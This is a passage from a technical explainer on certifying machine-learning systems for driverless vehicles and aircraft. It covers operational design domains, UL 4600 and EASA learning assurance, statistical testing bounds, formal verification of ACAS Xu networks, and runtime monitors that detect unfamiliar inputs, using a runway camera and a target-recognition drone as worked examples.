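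A developer who rules out a condition also has to argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a vehicle's ODD excludes snow, but unforecast snow may still fall during a trip. The safety case therefore has to show that the vehicle can stop in its lane when this happens, and that it will need to do so rarely enough for the extra risk to be acceptable. In another example, the developer excludes unpaved roads by leaving them off the map, and then has to show how it will quickly update the map when workers strip a paved road for resurfacing. Similarly, a developer who excludes rain for the drone would have to show what the drone does when rain begins during a flight, and estimate how often that will happen.

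Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why this duty is new. Older safety standards also limited their claims to a defined environment, but a pilot or driver could be expected to avoid extreme weather. Without that person, the system itself has to refuse a mission outside its ODD and respond safely when a sudden change forces it out. Koopman and Widen therefore argue that enforcing the ODD belongs in the definition of safety.

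They also say the standards treat risk differently. Under ISO 26262, the established standard for car electronics, engineers typically reduce the risk of each hazard separately and call the system safe when no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 relates acceptability to the overall risk and highly recommends summing the risks. Summing matters for an ODD with many rare exclusions, because twenty kinds of exit can each pose a negligible risk and still add up to a serious one.

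UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable levels of risk, according to UL's announcement of the first edition (UL, 2020). An independent assessor, who may work for the developer, checks the safety case. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard. Conformance therefore shows that the developer has made a full argument, but someone else must still decide whether a failure rate of, say, one in a thousand is acceptable. Some developers combine UL 4600 with other standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) pairs it with an ISO document that covers risk criteria and validation metrics.

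Government approval rules can give the ODD legal force. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping on highways, requires the manufacturer to declare the types of situations in which the system will ask the driver to take over. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to describe the ODD. The vehicle must recognize the ODD's limits and, on reaching one, carry out a maneuver that ends in a minimal risk condition. The EU regulation also comes closer than UL 4600 to setting a pass mark, because it offers an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation.

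### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities approve conventional software largely on evidence about how engineers developed it. Engineers trace each requirement to code and each piece of code to a requirement, then test both. This method, called development assurance, does not work for a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement such as "find the runway in light rain".

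EASA's substitute is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must meet its requirements, generalize to new data and remain robust. De Cacqueray and colleagues describe the process as two V-shaped sequences joined into a W. In the first, engineers write the requirements and the model-level domain, collect matching data, train the model, and check the data and the model against the requirements. In the second, they put the trained model on its target hardware and check it again.

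The model-level domain links these steps. Under EASA's objectives, the developer traces its parameters to the system-level domain, collects data according to it, and checks the data for completeness and representativeness. Training, validation and test sets must be independent, although EASA may relax this for less critical uses. The requirements must also include monitoring the domain and detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Together, these objectives address all five premises, but Werner and colleagues note that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them.

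Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, applies only to models that are "frozen" at approval, and it limits how safety-critical they may be. Aviation assigns airborne software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept models trained on labeled examples only at levels C to E, because it lacks accepted methods for some of the most demanding objectives at the higher levels. For models trained on unlabeled data, the highest acceptable level is D.

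A network's level depends on how the rest of the system uses its output. De Cacqueray and colleagues assign level D to the refueling network and level E, the least demanding, to a network that recognizes military targets from a surveillance drone. The second network gets level E because a human operator receives its output and makes the decisions. That reason would no longer hold if the drone acted on the output without an operator.

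In early December 2026, neither the EASA framework nor the industry standard is final:

- EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on June 3, 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and advanced automation with no human present. Comments closed on August 12.
- EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but the overview of its AI work that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference mentions only the first.
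- The joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is running late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, six months before the current target.

The standard is initially limited to models trained offline on labeled examples. This suits the perception model, which learns from labeled pictures, better than the control model, since developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning. A control network trained that way can also be frozen, so freezing a model does not by itself bring it within the standard. A separate EUROCAE document on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target date of June 30, 2027.

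### What 3,000 clean approaches show

Suppose the runway network fails on a share $p$ of approaches. If the approaches are independent, the chance of $n$ approaches without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a statistician looks for the value of $p$ that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

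The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 3,000 clean approaches, the bound is one failure in a thousand. A network that fails once in a thousand approaches would have about a 5% chance of passing this test.

The bound requires the approaches to be independent, and pictures from the same approach are not independent of each other. At 40 m/s, the 4,700 m approach takes just under two minutes, and a camera taking 25 pictures a second would record almost 3,000 in that time. They would all have the same sun, runway and dirt on the lens, so they are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

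A single failure in 3,000 approaches raises the bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a thousand, and the developer would need about 4,750 approaches with only that one failure to bring it back to one in a thousand. Retraining the network to remove the failure creates a new model, so the count starts again from zero. If a developer tests ten networks on 3,000 approaches each, and each has a true failure rate of one in a thousand, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show no failures. The authority therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

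A failure that could destroy a large aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is a much stricter requirement than one in a thousand. By the same formula, demonstrating this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft.

Two papers from 1993 describe this problem for conventional software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that if an observer has no other evidence, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined a possible solution, running several separately written programs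 and letting them vote. If three programs each fail once in a thousand hours and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion hours. But showing that the failures are independent at such low rates would require the same impossible amount of testing.

Aviation therefore relies on development assurance and backup equipment for its strictest targets. Learned models have no equally mature substitute for development assurance, so EASA's limit on criticality makes sense. Level C corresponds to "major" failures, which under aviation guidance should occur less than once per 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 hours without such a failure, which a hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could accumulate in one year. Demonstrating the EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles would take 30 million hours without a death. A manufacturer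 with a large fleet might accumulate those hours, but only after putting the vehicles on the road.

### The domain is a set, but the tests are a sample

An ODD defines which conditions are allowed, but usually not how often each will occur. A different mix of conditions can change the failure rate, as in the drone's snowy winter, so the 3/n bound applies to future approaches only if they come from the same mix as the test approaches.

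Suppose the developer flies 2,970 of the 3,000 approaches in dry weather and 30 in light rain, both inside the domain, and the network never fails. The bound on the overall failure rate is 0.1%, but the bound for rain, based on only 30 approaches, is about 10%. A network that never fails in dry weather but fails on 5% of rainy approaches would have about a 21% chance of passing this test ($0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$). If that network stayed inside its domain but flew half its approaches in light rain, as it might at a wetter airfield, it would fail on 2.5% of all approaches, 25 times the certified rate.

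The developer can avoid dependence on the mix by establishing the bound separately for each condition. If there are $k$ conditions and the developer wants 95% confidence that every one has a failure rate of at most $p$, a safe number of clean tests is

$$n_{\text{total}} = k \cdot \frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{p}.$$

The logarithm grows with $k$ because more conditions give a bad network more chances to pass by luck. For ten conditions and a limit of one in a thousand, the formula gives about 5,300 tests per condition, or 53,000 in total. For the 4,096 combinations in the narrow twelve-attribute domain, it gives a total of about 46 million tests, which would take almost a year and a half at one test per second.

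Even this result depends on the mix of situations within each condition. "Light rain" includes both a drizzle at noon and steady rain near sunset, and the bound for light rain applies to the mix of the two that the tester sampled. Dividing the domain more finely reduces the problem but requires more tests.

An approach that takes less work is to keep the results for each condition separate and recompute the total for each place of use. Smart, Stetson and Jesudesan (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs*, express the risk of an ODD as a sum over its scenarios. With this breakdown, an authority could see that the evidence for rain is too thin before approving the rainy airfield. But it would need a reliable forecast of the mix of conditions. A weather service could reasonably be asked for one, but it is much harder to obtain when an enemy can change the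 mix deliberately.

### The risk from leaving the domain

The calculations so far cover only use inside the domain. Let $q$ be the share of use that happens outside it, and let $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ be the failure rates inside and outside. The total risk is

$$R = (1-q)\, r_{\text{in}} + q\, r_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose the system meets its certified rate of 0.001 inside the domain but fails on 20% of uses outside it, and 2% of use is outside. Then

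$$R = 0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.00498,$$

or about 0.005, five times the certified figure. About 80% of the failures come from 2% of the use. Improving the model inside the domain would barely help, since the total would still be 0.004 if it never failed there. To keep the total at no more than twice the certified rate, the developer would have to hold use outside the domain to about 0.5%.

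The failure rate outside the domain accounts for the protection that the monitor and the fallback provide. If the drone detects the rain and turns back safely, that flight counts as use outside the domain but not as a failure. Likewise, in UL's snow example, $q$ is small because snow is rare where the vehicle is deployed, and $r_{\text{out}}$ is tolerable because the vehicle can stop in its lane.

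Both numbers are hard to estimate. Developers usually run few tests outside the domain, because the certificate does not cover use there. Fifteen tests without a failure would give an upper bound on $r_{\text{out}}$ of just under 0.2, so a figure like the one in the example might reflect a lack of evidence rather than observed failures. To support a claim that $q$ is below 0.5%, the developer would need about 600 independent uses without an exit, and would have to be sure of noticing any exit that occurred. Those uses must also be ordinary missions rather than test flights, because test crews deliberately fly in the conditions they have planned for.

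### What formal proof adds for small control networks

A formal proof can show that a network never gives a certain kind of output for any input in a defined set. The proof holds regardless of how often each input occurs, so a change in the mix of inputs does not invalidate it. Proof therefore suits an ODD, which is also a set.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers replaced its lookup table of about two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that together take up only a few megabytes. The developers of PYCASX also replaced the table with neural networks. The inputs are numbers with clear physical meanings. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) reproduces an ACAS Xu domain with six of them: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative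 heading, the speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they come too close. If each number has a minimum and a maximum, the domain is a six-dimensional box.

A tiny network shows how such a proof works. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and two internal units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

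Suppose the safety requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach at most 1, so a first estimate gives $y \le 2$, which is too loose to prove the requirement. The solver then considers two cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. The other case is symmetric, so $y$ is at most 1 there too. The solver has therefore proved the requirement for all of the infinitely many points in the box without testing any of them.

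Every such unit can double the number of cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. A practical solver uses estimates to rule out most cases without examining them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017), which checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, a certain network advises a strong right turn. The solver proved several properties, sometimes after hours or days of computing. It also found counterexamples to others, each a specific input that engineers can examine. Later solvers are much faster. The annual competition for neural network verifiers has used ACAS Xu properties as a benchmark, and the leading programs solve nearly all of them within the limit of about two minutes each.

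Whether two aircraft collide depends on a whole sequence of advice and movements, so correct advice at each moment does not guarantee that they will miss each other. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore combined proofs about networks with a model of how aircraft move, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). For systems inspired by the ACAS X family, they proved that the networks keep the aircraft apart as long as both aircraft move within stated limits. When they relaxed those limits, unsafe encounters became possible. So the limits are part of the domain, and the proof doesn't apply to an aircraft that turns more sharply than they allow.

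*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes a design that divides the input space into small boxes and uses the network only in boxes where a solver has proved that the network's advice is acceptable. The proof therefore determines the network's domain. Elsewhere, the system falls back on a retained part of the original table, which takes the same inputs and has known outputs.

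PYCASX continues this line of work and adds the detailed written domains that the early ACAS Xu studies lacked. But approval remains difficult. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report hosted by the US government, reviews verification methods for uses including flight control and collision avoidance, but still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

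A proof covers only the stated property and the mathematical model of the network. If a faulty radar reports an aircraft at 5 km when it is at 500 m, the network may give advice that is provably correct for the wrong situation. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that small rounding differences can break a solver's guarantee. The authority therefore needs evidence about the sensors and the software that runs on the aircraft, as well as the proof.

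### Why camera images are harder

The runway camera's input is an image, and a grayscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of a million numbers, compared with six for collision avoidance. Size is part of the difficulty, but solvers keep improving, and the larger problem is stating what to prove.

For collision avoidance, an engineer can limit the distance input to a range such as 500 to 1,000 m. Pixel ranges can't define "a picture of a runway in light rain" in the same way. If every pixel may take any value from 0 to 255, the set of allowed inputs includes every possible picture, and nearly all of them look like static. Pictures of a runway are a tiny, irregularly shaped part of that set, and the developer used a learned model because nobody can describe that part exactly in terms of pixels.

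Researchers often prove only that the network's answer for one picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as 2 steps out of 255. This rules out errors from faint sensor noise. It doesn't cover a shadow across the runway, which may change many pixels by 50 steps or more, or a slight turn of the camera, which can do the same along every sharp edge. Because each proof applies only to pictures close to the chosen one, the developer still has to show that the chosen pictures represent the approaches the aircraft will fly, which was already the weakest premise.

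Another method replaces the camera with a second network. Katz, Corso and colleagues, in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a generator to produce such pictures from a few numbers, including the aircraft's position and heading, and joined it to the steering network. A solver could then analyze the combined network over a small box of numeric inputs. The resulting guarantee covers every picture the generator can produce, so it excludes real pictures with snow or a dirty lens if the generator can't produce them. Only a comparison with real pictures can show how much is missing.

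For the drone, proof is therefore more useful for the control model than for the perception model. A solver might prove that the control network never issues an engagement command when the description contains no military vehicle. Checking whether a description such as "truck, 300 meters ahead" is right still requires tests with pictures, and how far those tests can be trusted depends on how closely the pictures match what the drone will see.

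## Can a system detect that it has left its domain?

A system can usually detect that it has left its domain when an onboard instrument measures the condition that changed. Detection is much less reliable when the change appears only in the camera's images. A monitor then has to detect that an image is unfamiliar or that the perception network has processed it incorrectly. In published tests, such monitors miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

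### Three things to check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of runtime monitor. A domain monitor checks whether measured conditions still satisfy the ODD. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An error monitor, which the paper calls an "out-of-model-scope" monitor, looks for signs that the model's output is wrong.

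The results of these checks can differ. Suppose the developer of the drone's network collected all its training pictures around noon, in clear air.

| Situation | Conditions satisfy the ODD | Picture is familiar | Output is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a pasture at noon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truck lost in glare just after sunrise | Yes | No | No |
| Truck behind thin smoke at noon | Yes | No | Yes |
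| Truck in a drizzle too fine for the camera to show | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tractor at noon that the network labels a truck | Yes | Yes | No |

Daylight is an allowed condition, but the low sun after sunrise still produces an unfamiliar image. A perfect domain monitor would raise an alarm only for the drizzle, even though the network's output there is correct. A perfect out-of-distribution monitor would reject the glare and the smoke but accept the tractor. Only a perfect error monitor would reject exactly the two wrong outputs, and building one requires another source of the right answer.

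*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should judge monitors by the wrong outputs they catch, because "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. In one example, a network classifies 94% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 80%, 55% and 38% as the researchers brighten the photographs in three steps, and no step is obviously where they become unfamiliar. But a certificate also needs a domain monitor. If the domain excludes drizzle, the network may still be right in drizzle, but the developer has no evidence of how often it will be.

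The remedy also depends on what went wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives three examples of traffic signs that a European car might misread. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, so the car should not be driving where such signs are used. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but appears in too few training pictures, so the developer needs more data. The network may fail to learn a third sign because of the training settings, in which case the developer has to change them and retrain it.

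### Measuring the listed conditions

A domain monitor reads a sensor and compares the value with a written limit, such as one in the runway camera's table. These checks are short rules, so engineers can verify them as they would conventional software.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, list limits for a self-parking car. Heavy rain starts at 7.7 mm per hour, and the densest of five fog classes covers visibility below 60 m. They decide what to measure by starting from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and working backward to the events and conditions that could cause it, so each measurement is tied to a particular way of causing harm.

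They also use simulated drives to refine the limits automatically, but the results are less convincing. One learned rule places a car driving faster than 57 km/h in heavy rain inside the domain when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is better. One would expect the reverse, so the rule probably reflects chance patterns in the simulated drives. An engineer should review any learned limit before it becomes part of a certificate.

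Some listed conditions, such as worn lane markings, have no dedicated instrument to measure them. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, could recognize such conditions. They collected ten pictures of each of 232 conditions. The best model named the right condition for 73% of the pictures, which they consider too low for use on board a vehicle. They see more promise in checking a route in advance, when a person can correct mistakes. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and current ones may well do better, but they would still be learned perception models that rely on camera pictures.

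### Scoring unfamiliar pictures

Many monitors use the perception network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an image before giving its answer. The developer records the features of the training images and calculates their average and spread. In operation, the monitor measures how far each new image's features are from the average and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

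With two uncorrelated features $z_1$ and $z_2$, averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, a common distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{z_1-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{z_2-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right)^2}.$$

Suppose two features have averages of 10 and 4 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture with feature values of 14 and 4.5 has a distance of about 2.2, while one with values of 10 and 6 has a distance of 4. With a threshold of 3, only the second picture raises an alarm, because its value of 6 is four standard deviations from the average. The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlations between features.

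Other methods use a separate model instead of the perception network. One method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and then rebuilds them. It learns to do this well for pictures like those in its training set, so a poorly rebuilt picture is probably unfamiliar. Another method trains a model to estimate how probable each picture is. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that models that fitted the familiar data better were sometimes worse at detecting unfamiliar data.

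Li and colleagues also show how distance scores fail. They trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. A dog scored as more unfamiliar than a picture from the training categories only 54% of the time, when random scores would give 50%. The network was not trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features.

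### Estimating the model's uncertainty

A classifier usually gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1. If the drone's network gives 0.55 to "truck" and 0.45 to "tractor", a monitor can reject the answer because the top score is low. More elaborate methods compare several answers. An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and disagreement between them counts as uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network repeatedly with different units randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

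These methods measure uncertainty about which label is right, which can be low even for a completely unfamiliar object. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that confidently labels an airplane as one or the other. Conversely, a picture that shows both a truck and a tractor may give an uncertain result even if the training set is full of such pictures.

In tests of 14 networks trained on a standard collection of photographs, monitors based on label scores accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures when their thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Estimating uncertainty about a network's weights did not solve the problem. In one experiment, this method got worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as the amount of training data grew, because the estimated uncertainty shrank.

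Uncertainty estimates may be more useful in combination with measured conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. Theirs combines the current conditions, how well the training data covers them, and the results of Monte Carlo dropout. Here is a simplified table with invented numbers:

| Conditions | Answers agree | Answers vary |
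|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99% likely to be right | 95% |
| Rain | 90% | 60% |

If the answers vary, the output has a 60% chance of being right in rain and a 95% chance in dry weather. When the rain sensor indicates an 80% chance of rain, the overall probability that the output is right is therefore 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and data can refine them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in a parking simulation but did not measure how many dangerous situations it caught or how many false alarms it raised, so its benefit remains unproven.

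### Checking whether sensors agree

A consistency check compares two estimates of the same quantity. Suppose the runway network draws a box 90 pixels wide around what it takes to be a runway, and the airport chart gives the runway's width as 45 m. With the lens from the earlier example, whose focal length is 2,000 pixels, the runway should be

$$d = \frac{f\,W}{w} = \frac{2{,}000 \times 45}{90} = 1{,}000 \text{ m}$$

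away. If GPS gives 3,000 m, something is wrong. The network may have marked a road, or the GPS may be faulty. The check cannot tell which, but either is a good reason not to rely on the result.

Small errors are harder to catch this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a distant runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and that an error of just over two pixels in locating its corners can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of meters.

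Monitors can also check consistency over time. If a truck disappears from the drone's output for one image and then returns, the perception model probably missed it. For control models, a monitor can look for erratic changes between successive planned actions, but this check would miss a robot that steadily does the wrong thing. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a system for mobile robots that pairs a detector of erratic behavior with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. Together they identified 18% more failures than either did alone.

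### A test on runway pictures

Dario and colleagues compared one monitor of each kind at finding a runway during landing. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio, and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. They counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. They counted an error on an image if the detector missed the runway or marked something else. By this strict measure, the detector erred on 20.2% of the images.

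The domain monitor used recorded position and orientation to check whether the aircraft was within a defined approach path. The out-of-distribution monitor calculated four simple properties of each picture (brightness, color saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are) and rejected pictures whose values were extreme for the training set. The error monitor grouped the detector's internal features from correct detections and rejected any new detection whose features fell outside the range of every group.

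In the table below, the first three columns of numbers are shares of all 2,212 images. The last column follows from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | n/a |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
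| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Each monitor caught mostly different errors, so the three together caught 48% of them. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But together the monitors also rejected about 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The detector still erred on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted, only slightly less than the original 20.2%.

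The domain and out-of-distribution monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors. This matters less for the domain monitor, whose purpose is to keep the system in conditions the evidence covers. The error monitor did better, since 38% of the results it rejected were wrong. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

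The monitors were also tested on pictures with added blur, fog, noise or brightness. With the mildest noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected nearly every picture, although the detector was right on 68% of them. With medium "frosted glass" blur, it rejected 19% of the pictures but caught only 16% of the errors, slightly worse than chance. A monitor based on simple image properties can therefore reject far too many pictures under one disturbance and miss most of the errors under another.

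### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that performs much better in tests can produce mostly false alarms, because exits are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are outside the domain, and the monitor catches 95% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of the inputs inside. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are outside, and the monitor catches 95 of those. The other 9,900 are inside, and it raises an alarm on 495 of them. The share of alarms that are genuine is

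$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%.$$

If only 0.1% of inputs were outside the domain, the share of alarms that are genuine would fall to about 2%. This share drops as a developer matches the domain more closely to the place of use, because fewer inputs then fall outside it.

A system that stops at every alarm would make about five needless stops for each real exit it detects. Many of the real exits would also have been harmless. If the model fails on 20% of inputs outside the domain, stopping at the 95 genuine alarms would prevent 19 failures. The system would stop 590 times in total, or about 31 times for each failure prevented.

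False alarms accumulate over a mission. If a drone makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, during a flight that never leaves the domain, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. A drone that turned back at every alarm would abandon almost two-thirds of these valid missions.

Whether a false alarm is acceptable depends on the consequences of stopping. A parking robot can wait ten seconds and look again. Ünal and colleagues point out that in dense traffic an unnecessary fallback is itself a safety hazard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* warns that too many false alarms also make operators distrust the monitor. Operators who distrust it may well ignore later alarms.

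The developer can raise the threshold so that the monitor reacts only to stronger signs of an exit. If this cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the detection rate to 60%, about 55% of alarms would be genuine, but the monitor would miss 40% of exits instead of 5%.

Another option is to require several alarms in a row. If errors in successive pictures were independent, requiring three alarms would reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01% and still catch 86% of exits. About 99% of alarms would then be genuine. But successive pictures are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two. Waiting a second between pictures would make them more independent, but at 40 m/s the aircraft would cover 80 m before the third picture. *Physical AI* therefore recommends judging a monitor by its missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the consequences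 of intervening, not by detection accuracy alone.

### When the monitor shares the model's blind spots

A monitor trained on the same data as the model may fail on the same inputs. If the training set contains no tractors, the model may have no features that distinguish a tractor from a truck. In that case, a monitor that uses those features can't detect that a tractor is unfamiliar, so it accepts the model's error.

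Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from the features themselves. They trained a classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures using a network's features, and gave it examples of both, which a real monitor would not have. The classifier still could not fully separate them. With features from the largest network, which was trained on an internet-scale collection of pictures, it ranked a familiar picture as more unfamiliar than an unfamiliar one in over 5% of pairs. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier than their simple linear one might do better. Still, the result suggests that much larger networks reduce the problem without removing it.

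The same weakness appears with noisy runway pictures. As Dario and colleagues increased the noise, the detector's error rate rose from 32% to 82% of images, while the share of errors that the error monitor caught fell from 12% to 6%. They explain that disturbances to the detector also affect a monitor that depends on it. A simpler reason may also be that the monitor examines the features of each detection, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the detector finds nothing.

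Adding unfamiliar examples to the training set helps only if they resemble what the system will encounter. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an "other" category of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognized bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. A developer who knows that tractors will cause trouble can add pictures of tractors, but can't do the same for vehicles they haven't thought of.

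A domain monitor has a similar problem when a listed condition can be checked only through perception. The written domain in the runway experiment requires clear daylight, distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft on the approach path to exactly one runway. The monitor checked only the aircraft's position and orientation. To check that the runway is fully visible, a system has to find the runway in the picture, which is the task in doubt. "No unknown obstacles" is harder to check, because the monitor would have to recognize a kind of object that nobody has described to it.

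Monitoring a network's internal features may help with part of this. Valentin and colleagues split the internal features of a runway network into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content if it behaved the same way across four sources of pictures, as runway edges should, and as style if it changed with things like haze or color. Their monitor checks whether the network has found enough of the patterns that matter for the task. Using 34 of them, it ranked a bad case above a good one 96% of the time on an artificial dataset. This kind of monitor could catch a network that relies on haze instead of runway edges, but it still depends on patterns the network learned, and its performance on real approaches is unknown.

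### Independent sensors and simple limits

The best way to address the circularity problem is to use a source of information that does not depend on the network. A laser rangefinder can detect a solid surface 40 m ahead even if no camera network has been trained on that kind of object. A vehicle that only needs to avoid hitting things can stop without identifying the obstacle. In the runway experiment, the out-of-distribution monitor didn't use the detector's features. Under severe noise it rejected every picture, including all those with errors, while the error monitor caught only 6% of the errors.

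The benefit of a second sensor depends on how independent the two sensors' misses are. If a camera misses 2% of obstacles and a rangefinder misses 5%, and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle 0.1% of the time. But if dense smoke hides 1% of obstacles from both, the joint miss rate is at least 1%, which is ten times as high. The developer therefore needs to test the sensors together in the conditions most likely to affect both.

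Conservative thresholds allow for measurement error. If the ODD allows up to 2.5 mm of rain per hour and the gauge can be wrong by 0.5 mm, the alarm should sound at 2.0 mm. A missing or outdated reading should count as an exit, because otherwise a broken gauge would look the same as dry weather. Such margins reduce valid operating time, but the developer can calculate by how much from weather records before deployment.

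An alarm also has to come early enough and lead to the right action, since a driverless car can detect a hazard and still drive on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. For the runway camera, the entry for rain might require the aircraft to break off the approach within five seconds after the rainfall reading exceeds 2.0 mm per hour.

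These remedies work better for avoiding obstacles than for identifying targets. A rangefinder can show that an object is the size of a truck, and a heat sensor can show that its engine is warm, but many tractors would give the same readings. Physical checks can rule out some mistakes, such as a "truck" that is half a meter long, but the drone still depends on its camera network for the distinction that matters most. An enemy who can manipulate the sensors can also hide the drone's exit from its domain or set off false alarms. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of radio networks, notes that existing guarantees for systems that switch to a backup controller assume that the monitor's measurement errors are either zero or random.

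## What do driverless-car failures show about the limits of a declared domain?

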